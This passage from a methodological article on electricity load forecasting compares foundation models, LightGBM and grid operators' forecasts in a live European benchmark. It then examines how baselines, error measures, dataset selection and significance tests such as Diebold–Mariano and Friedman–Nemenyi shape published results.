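TimesFM 2.5 is the outlier, because adding weather data increased its load error by 31 percent. The model cannot take covariates directly in this test, so the software first fits a linear regression on the weather and the model then forecasts what remains. Genov and colleagues attribute the increase to that regression, which extrapolates poorly from 28 days of data.

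Weather did help the ensembles a little. Over the same 14 days, the median of five foundation models had a relative load error of 0.606 with past load only and 0.569 with covariates. The two-year LightGBM was less accurate on load than most of these models, but adding it as a sixth member lowered the error to 0.546, probably because its errors differed from theirs.

### Do any models beat the grid operators?

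A grid operator's forecast is the natural standard for judging a national load model, because bidders can get it for free. European operators have to publish it by 10:00. Their forecasts do more than repeat the previous week's load. For example, Austria's operator, APG, uses past load, the type of day with a holiday calendar, and a temperature forecast for the next day, and publishes the result at 08:00, according to its *Total load forecast*.

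In the standings, t0-gamma and the best ensemble both beat the operators, but the result differs when they are compared on the same days and zones. The table shows each entry's load error relative to the operators', in percent.

| Entry | From the standings | Same days and zones |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble | −10 | 0 |
| t0-gamma with weather | −3 | +4 |
| Timestral with weather | −1 | +6 |
| Chronos-2 with weather | +5 | +8 |
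| TimesFM 3.0 with weather | +13 | +21 |
| LightGBM on weather, two years | +13 | +22 |

The operators' figure of 0.605 in the standings includes early October, before t0-gamma, Timestral and the ensembles had started. From 16 October, the operators' relative error was 0.56. The ensemble's apparent 10 percent lead came entirely from the difference in days covered. For t0-gamma and Timestral, the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Genov and colleagues repeatedly drew days at random from the record and recalculated the gap, and the resulting range includes zero for both models.

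Comparing only from 16 October also leaves out the days when the load models with covariates received the operators' load forecast as an input (except in the Netherlands, where the reference is another forecast). In those first days, a model could have looked good simply by copying the operator's forecast.

### France apart

t0-gamma and Timestral had 1 to 11 percent less error than the operators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, but 41 to 59 percent more in France. With France excluded from the four-zone average, their advantage is somewhere between 4 and 10 percent.

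Genov and colleagues do not explain the difference. France heats with electricity more than its neighbours do, so its load depends more on temperature, and an operator with decades of data has a much better basis for estimating that effect than a model with 28 days. If this explains the difference, the French operator's lead over the general models might grow in winter. But the weather inputs reduced Chronos-2's load error by at most 10 percent in any zone. Either the model made poor use of them, or the French operator's advantage comes from something else, such as better information about large consumers.

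The other three results also need some caution, because an operator's forecast and the load data used for scoring do not always measure the same quantity. For instance, Western Denmark's official wind forecast has been about a fifth below measured output for two years, which Genov and colleagues attribute to a difference in what the two series cover. A similar small mismatch in the load data would raise the operator's measured error but not the foundation model's, because the model learns the level of the published series from its history.

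The models also had newer information, because they ran at 11:30 and most operators' forecasts were already out by 10:00. The comparison is fair for a bidder, since both forecasts arrive in time, but it isn't a pure test of forecasting skill.

### A record of one mild autumn

The load results cover at most 28 days for Belgium and France, 22 for the Netherlands and 19 for Germany. That is enough data to show that a relative error of 1.5 is bad, but not to rank t0-gamma against Timestral.

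October was also unusual for the weekly rule because no public holiday fell on a working day in the four zones, All Saints' Day being a Sunday in 2026. The rule therefore did not make the double errors that hurt it so much in Portugal, and a full year would probably widen the gap between it and the best models. However, the change to winter time on 25 October hurt the rule, because for the following week it copied evenings when darkness had come an hour later by the clock.

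Danish load is missing because the public data were incomplete from 10 October, leaving only twelve days with scores. The Danish operator's forecasts were also faulty. On ten occasions, the published series stopped at about 11:00 on the delivery day and ended in a zero, which the benchmark's software treated as zero load for the rest of the day. Genov and colleagues found the error and cancelled those forecasts, which would otherwise have unfairly given the operator very poor scores.

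Each entry's settings were fixed before it went live, so nobody could tune a model on the days used for scoring. But Genov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose which models and periods to compare after seeing the results, though anyone can use the public forecasts and scores to repeat the comparisons on other periods.

EnergyBench also omits a useful baseline, the mean of the same weekday over the last four weeks. It would have been easy to add, since the 28-day history contains exactly four of each weekday. Without it, the results can't show how much of the 40 percent improvement a simple average could have achieved. If the first section's assumptions held, it would have achieved about half.

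### Energy-Arena and TS-Arena

Two other live benchmarks cover load, each with a different compromise. *Energy-Arena* also has a noon deadline, but participants run their own models and submit the forecasts. They may use any data available before the deadline, including commercial weather forecasts, because the platform's designers consider input restrictions hard to verify. The results can therefore show which forecasting service is most accurate, but not whether the model or the data made the difference. Participants might also skip difficult days, so Genov and colleagues argue that any platform accepting submissions has to penalise missing forecasts.

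In *TS-Arena* (2025), models forecast from each series' last published value, without weather data or a market deadline. The paper's load results come from a replay of 2025, not from live forecasts. The replay includes each model only from its release date onward, which prevents some leakage of test data into training. For example, Chronos-Bolt was released in November 2024, so it can't have trained on any of the 2025 data.

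In one-day-ahead forecasts of quarter-hourly German load, the largest Chronos-Bolt model had an average MASE of 0.259 and the seasonal naive forecast had 0.643, a ratio of 0.40. For load series from American grids, the ratio was 0.80. Air conditioning may explain part of the difference, because it makes load depend on the weather, and the models received no weather data. These are ratios of average MASE values, so they are not directly comparable with EnergyBench's. TS-Arena has since switched to a ranking based on the ratio of two models' errors on each series.

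TTM did far better in this replay than in EnergyBench. On German load, its newer version had a MASE of about 0.40, compared with 0.643 for the seasonal naive forecast, whereas in EnergyBench TTM lost to the weekly rule by 26 percent. EnergyBench's deadline may be the reason. The TTM version in TS-Arena forecasts 96 values at a time, which covers the whole task when the forecast starts right after the last reading. A forecast made at 11:30, with data up to 10:30, needs 150 values to reach the end of the next day. If EnergyBench uses the same version, TTM's own forecasts have to serve as input for everything after 10:30 on the delivery day, and any errors in them carry over into the afternoon and evening.

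## How the choice of baseline, data and error measure changes the verdict

The relative errors from Portugal, London, Erbil and the live European benchmark can't be compared directly, because researchers divided by different baselines and used different error measures. The table lists day-ahead or 24-hour forecasting tests that included a seasonal naive rule. "Pre-trained" means the best network was not trained on the load it forecast.

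| Load | Training data | Baseline | Measure | Best network, relative error | Best simple alternative, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 7 years | weekly rule | MAPE | 0.44 | none tested |
| 27 European countries (median) | 5 years | weekly rule | MAPE | 0.52 | none tested |
| Victoria, 2024 | pre-trained | daily rule | MAE | 0.53 | none tested |
| Four European zones, forecast at 11:30 | pre-trained | weekly rule | MAE | 0.57 | linear regression on past load, 0.83 |
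| Electricity dataset, 321 customers | 2 years | weekly rule | RMSE | 0.65 | linear layer, 0.72 |
| London, 50 homes together | 1 year | weekly rule | MAE | 0.85 | nearest neighbours, 0.88 |
| Delft, one building | 1 year | weekly rule | MAE | 0.87 | ridge regression, 0.77 |
| London, single homes | 10 months or more | daily rule | RMSE | 0.74 | linear model, 0.76 |
| German and British homes | pre-trained | daily rule | MAE | 0.73 | seven-day mean, 0.86 |
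| Erbil, daily totals of homes | pre-trained | weekly rule | MAE | 0.75 | exponential smoothing, 0.76 |

The best network beats the baseline in all ten rows. However, most rows show only the best of several networks, chosen by its score on the test data, which makes the result less impressive. Including the London communities with six months of data or less would add rows above 1, where the baseline wins.

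Large grids have the lowest relative errors, from 0.44 to 0.57, but nobody tested a simple alternative to the network in the three rows with the largest gains. Where researchers did test one, it usually achieved most of the network's error reduction. Exponential smoothing achieved 93 percent of the best network's error reduction in Erbil, and a linear regression beat the network in Delft. The four European zones are the only large grids in the table with a simple alternative, and a regression there achieved only about two fifths of the network's gain. This suggests that networks have a real advantage on large grids, though a single autumn month is weak evidence.

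### Season length and averaging

The daily rule's error was 1.9 times the weekly rule's in the four European zones, 1.5 times in Portugal and about the same in Erbil, where demand differs little between weekends and working days. A network with 40 percent less error than the weekly rule would therefore have 69 percent less error than the daily rule in the European zones, 61 percent less in Portugal and 39 percent less in Erbil.

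Repeating yesterday's values is sometimes a harder baseline to beat than repeating last week's. For the electricity prices that Genov and colleagues also forecast, it gave less than half the error. Researchers can avoid using the weaker baseline by testing both and comparing the network with the more accurate one.

A baseline that averages several past periods can greatly shrink a network's lead, because averaging carries less random variation into the forecast than repeating a single period. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on monthly sales to 1,887 business customers of a US marketplace for technical repair work. The foundation model TimesFM 2.5 had 24 percent less error than repeating the same month of the previous year, but only 2 percent less than a weighted average of about three months. Chronos-2 did slightly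 worse than that average.

Household load shows the same effect, though it is weaker than in the sales data. For the German and British homes, replacing the daily rule with a seven-day mean as the baseline cut the lead of the best pre-trained models from 27 to 15 percent.

### One total or many customers

Islam and Mohammed's main result is that their company's own forecast ranks much higher when they measure errors on total sales than on individual customers. This forecast takes sales from the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent growth. On the company's total sales, it came second of 19 methods, and none was significantly better. On individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. When they compared only the 19 methods from the total-sales test, using the same forecast dates at both levels, it still fell from second to 17th.

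They attribute this to the ups and downs of individual customers cancelling out in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7 percent of its average level and the median customer's sales by 32 percent. A similar rule came first of seven on total monthly sales at Walmart and last of seven on individual products in individual stores. In Australian tourism data, where even the individual series are smooth, the rule again dropped to last place, but only one of its six rivals was significantly better.

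Electricity load doesn't follow this pattern. The London networks' relative error hardly changed between one home and a hundred, and the networks did best on whole countries, probably because the effect of a cold spell doesn't cancel out across homes. We therefore can't use a result from retail sales to predict whether aggregating load will make networks look better or worse against the baseline.

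### What the forecaster knew

Adding information can change a result more than changing the architecture does. In New England, adding recent load as an input cut the boosted trees' error by 42 percent. When forecasts are due early, as in the live benchmark, some of that recent data is not yet available.

It is easy to overlook that a model's inputs would not be available in time to make the forecast. Genov and colleagues note that several studies of day-ahead prices used official wind and solar forecasts that come out after 18:00, although the auction closes at noon. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a model uses a summary of the whole current day as an input. That model can't run until midnight, so people who work from nine to five would get its next-day forecast only on the day it is supposed to predict.

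### Which errors count

The choice of error measure reversed the result most clearly for the London homes, where the networks beat the daily rule on MAE and RMSE but lost on MAPE. MAPE can also hide missed peaks in national load, a problem Hewamalage and colleagues describe for seasonal data in general. Underforecasting a 6,000 MW evening peak by 300 MW and a 3,000 MW night load by 150 MW both count as 5 percent errors, although the grid operator has to find twice as much extra power in the evening.

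The choice between MAE and RMSE also affects the result. In the live European benchmark, t0-gamma forecasts the median, which suits MAE, while the two-year LightGBM model forecasts the mean, which suits RMSE. Over the same days and all four targets, t0-gamma's error was 6 percent lower than LightGBM's by MAE but only 1 percent lower by RMSE. Counting wins can also give a different result from comparing total error. On wind and solar, LightGBM had a lower error than the grid operators in only 44 percent of comparisons, but its total error was about the same as theirs.

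The choice of forecast hours can also change which model has the lower error. Bansal (2026), in *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, tested an LSTM, a transformer and LightGBM on hourly load in Chandigarh, India. For the load exactly 24 hours ahead, the LSTM had a MAPE of 7.15 percent and LightGBM 8.38 percent. Averaged over all 24 hours, the LSTM had 8.09 percent and LightGBM 7.81 percent. Bansal's list of day-ahead results compares the LSTM's score for hour 24 with LightGBM's 24-hour average, which makes the LSTM look better.

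### Tuning, ensembles and the test period

A network's score depends on how much effort went into it. Retuning the Portuguese MLP changed its error by almost as much as the gap between the best and worst designs. Combining the forecasts of several networks can matter even more. In Portugal, the median forecast of 30 LSTMs had 34 percent less error than a typical single TFT, while the median forecast of 30 TFTs had 17 percent less error than a typical single LSTM. A researcher could make either design look better by building an ensemble only for that one.

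The test period affects the model's and the baseline's errors, usually by different amounts, so relative error varies between periods. In Victoria, t0-alpha's relative error was 0.44 in one year and 0.62 in another. A test that makes only one forecast per series is especially sensitive to the period chosen. If that forecast covers Christmas week, the result mostly reflects accuracy at Christmas. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend moving the forecast date forward through the test period and forecasting again each time.

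### How easily a choice of datasets makes a model look best

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of test data can favour a particular method. They ran seven classical and six neural methods on thirteen datasets, including tourism figures, retail sales and readings from electrical transformer stations. They then ranked the methods on subsets of these datasets, varying the subset size, and looked for the subsets that favoured each method.

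Depending on which four datasets are chosen, reportedly the usual number in published studies, six of the thirteen methods could come first and ten could finish in the top three. With three datasets, seven could come first and twelve could finish in the top three. Informer could look like the best method on as many as five datasets, although its rank on single datasets ranged from first to last. Exponential smoothing and N-HiTS had the best median ranks, and exponential smoothing was the steadier of the two.

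There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from thirteen, so it isn't surprising that many methods do well on at least one selection. The results show how far selection could mislead, but they don't measure how often researchers exploit it. Roque and colleagues count unrepresentative choices as cherry-picking even when they are accidental. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent, but ten methods could still reach the top three.

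*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selecting datasets can change the verdict, using the related task of classifying time series. Its example method deletes the first quarter of every series and then applies a standard technique. This beats the same technique without the deletion on all twenty datasets that the researchers chose to show, though they knew from the full archive that it was a bad idea.

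Load-forecasting researchers have few public datasets. According to the *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting*, only 52 of 221 papers used openly available data, and 22 of those used the same Irish smart-meter trial. Some households in that trial were on experimental tariffs, so their load may not be typical. When many papers use the same homes, researchers can also end up designing models around those homes' peculiarities.

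A few datasets can sometimes rank models much as the full set would. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected datasets by their measurable features, without looking at how the models performed on them. With the best selection method, five of 112 classification datasets produced a ranking of models that had a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, the same approach was hardly better than choosing at random. They did not test it on forecasting.

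### When a difference is more than chance

The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether one forecast is more accurate than another by more than chance would explain. For daily load forecasts, let $d_t$ be the first forecast's total absolute error on day $t$ minus the second's. With $n$ days and an average difference $\bar d$, the test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat v / n}}, \qquad \hat v = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k$$

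where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, $DM$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The test needs a fairly long period in which the average difference does not drift, and enough covariance terms to account for runs of similar days. Treating hourly errors as independent is a serious mistake. If one forecast beats the other by the same amount in all 24 hours of a day, those hours are one piece of evidence, and counting them as 24 makes the test statistic $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$ times too large. Adding up each day's errors before running the test avoids most of this problem.

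The same problem arises across customers, because many of them react to the same events. Islam and Mohammed found no method significantly better than the company's rule when they tested 126 errors from the company's total sales. When they tested 66,068 errors from individual customers, nearly every difference was significant. To check this result, they averaged the differences within each calendar month, which left 25 values. All 19 methods that had beaten the rule were still significantly better.

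Comparing one baseline with 24 rivals also raises the risk of a false alarm. Even if all 24 were as accurate as the baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 71 percent, assuming independent tests. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore call for a correction, such as dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. They also point out that the test compares two forecasts, not necessarily two methods. A significant win for one trained network does not show that the same design would win again from a different random start.

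For many methods and many series, researchers often use ranks. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each series and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, the Nemenyi method gives the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant:

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of series or days, and $q$ is a constant from a table. For five methods and 365 days, $q$ is 2.73 at the 5 percent level and the critical difference is 0.32 ranks.

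Ranking the methods keeps large customers from dominating the result, but it ignores the size of the errors, so a method can rank first by being slightly better on most days even if it is much worse on a few. The test also assumes that the series or days are independent, but neighbouring countries and consecutive days are not. When Islam and Mohammed kept only one forecast date per customer, the critical difference rose from 0.37 to 0.92.

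Adding weak methods to a comparison can hide a real difference between the others, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. Adding five models that always rank below the five in the example leaves the original five's average ranks unchanged but raises the critical difference from 0.32 to 0.71.

Genov and colleagues resample their record by whole days, with repeats allowed, because all the forecasts for a given day depend on the same weather. Over 18 days of load, wind and solar forecasts, Timestral's error was 11 percent higher than the grid operators' error, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 23 percent.

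That interval may be too narrow, because drawing days one at a time treats them as independent. Cold spells last several days, and the weekly rule copies demand from a week earlier, so an unusual day also causes an error the following week. Drawing blocks of 28 consecutive days would keep together three quarters of the pairs of days that are a week apart, but a one-month record contains only one such block. Resampling also can't add weather missing from the record, so an interval computed from October data can't be used to judge how the forecasts compare in January.

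### How often papers include a naive forecast

Hopf, Hartstang and Staake (2023), in *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, collected results for 421 models from 59 studies. They classed only 24 of the models, or 5.7 percent, as simple benchmarks. So at least 35 of the 59 studies had no simple benchmark, and the true number is probably higher, since some studies will have included more than one. The sample leaves out studies that did not report a MAPE, so the proportion in the wider literature could differ.

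Missing baselines made it harder for Hopf and colleagues to find out what makes load forecasts accurate. They had to compare MAPEs, which depend heavily on how predictable each load is. They found no significant effect of the forecast horizon, although forecasting a day ahead is normally harder than forecasting an hour ahead. Most studies also did not report the variance of their errors, so Hopf and colleagues had to weight the results by the amount of data instead.

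Some papers omit even more basic facts. The *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* could not identify the forecast horizon in 80 papers. Without the horizon, a reader with the same data cannot calculate the right naive forecast.

Six of twelve load studies from 2026 included a seasonal naive rule or a similar rule: the live European benchmark, the Victorian test, the German transmission-grid benchmark, and the studies of London homes, Erbil and Delft. The six without one were FETS, the Texas study, the three-region comparison by Kaljevic and colleagues, Nikseresht's study, Fischer's thesis and Bansal's paper. The twelve are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field.

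Bansal's omission of the naive forecasts is especially odd because the models received the load from one day and one week earlier as inputs, so both forecasts were already in the data. Bansal instead judged the networks against an industry standard of less than 7 percent error for day-ahead forecasts. The weekly naive forecast would meet that standard in Portugal, where its error was 4.29 percent.

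### Guidelines and what they cost

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend including a seasonal naive baseline and using several error measures, but naming one as the main measure because no forecast can be the best on all of them. They also warn against judging forecasts from plots. Almost any forecast looks good on a chart of several weeks of load, because the daily cycle dominates the chart and small timing errors are hard to see.

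Their advice on splitting the data depends on the model. With plenty of data, they prefer tests that move forward in time, and for LSTMs these may be the only valid option. For models that use only a fixed window of past values, randomly chosen test periods can work if the remaining errors show no pattern over time. Random test periods are mainly useful when the series is short.

One objection to adding baselines is that they take more work. Genov and colleagues ran ARIMA, exponential smoothing and three other classical methods for two weeks, then dropped them because they were not competitive on quarter-hourly data with 28 days of history. Islam and Mohammed left an older Chronos model out of some tests because it took about fifty times as long per series as the other foundation models.

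A baseline can also be wrong for the task, as the weekly rule is for wind. The best wind models in the live benchmark have 13 to 20 percent of the rule's error. For wind, Genov and colleagues treat the rule as a common unit, not as a measure of how hard wind is to forecast.

These are reasonable objections to adding dozens of fitted models, but they don't justify leaving out the weekly rule or a four-week mean. The most useful additional baseline is one that could explain the claimed gain more simply. A paper that credits its network with learning the effect of weather needs a comparison with a temperature regression. If the network's advantage comes from using recent load, a better test is a weekly profile corrected for yesterday's deviation from it.
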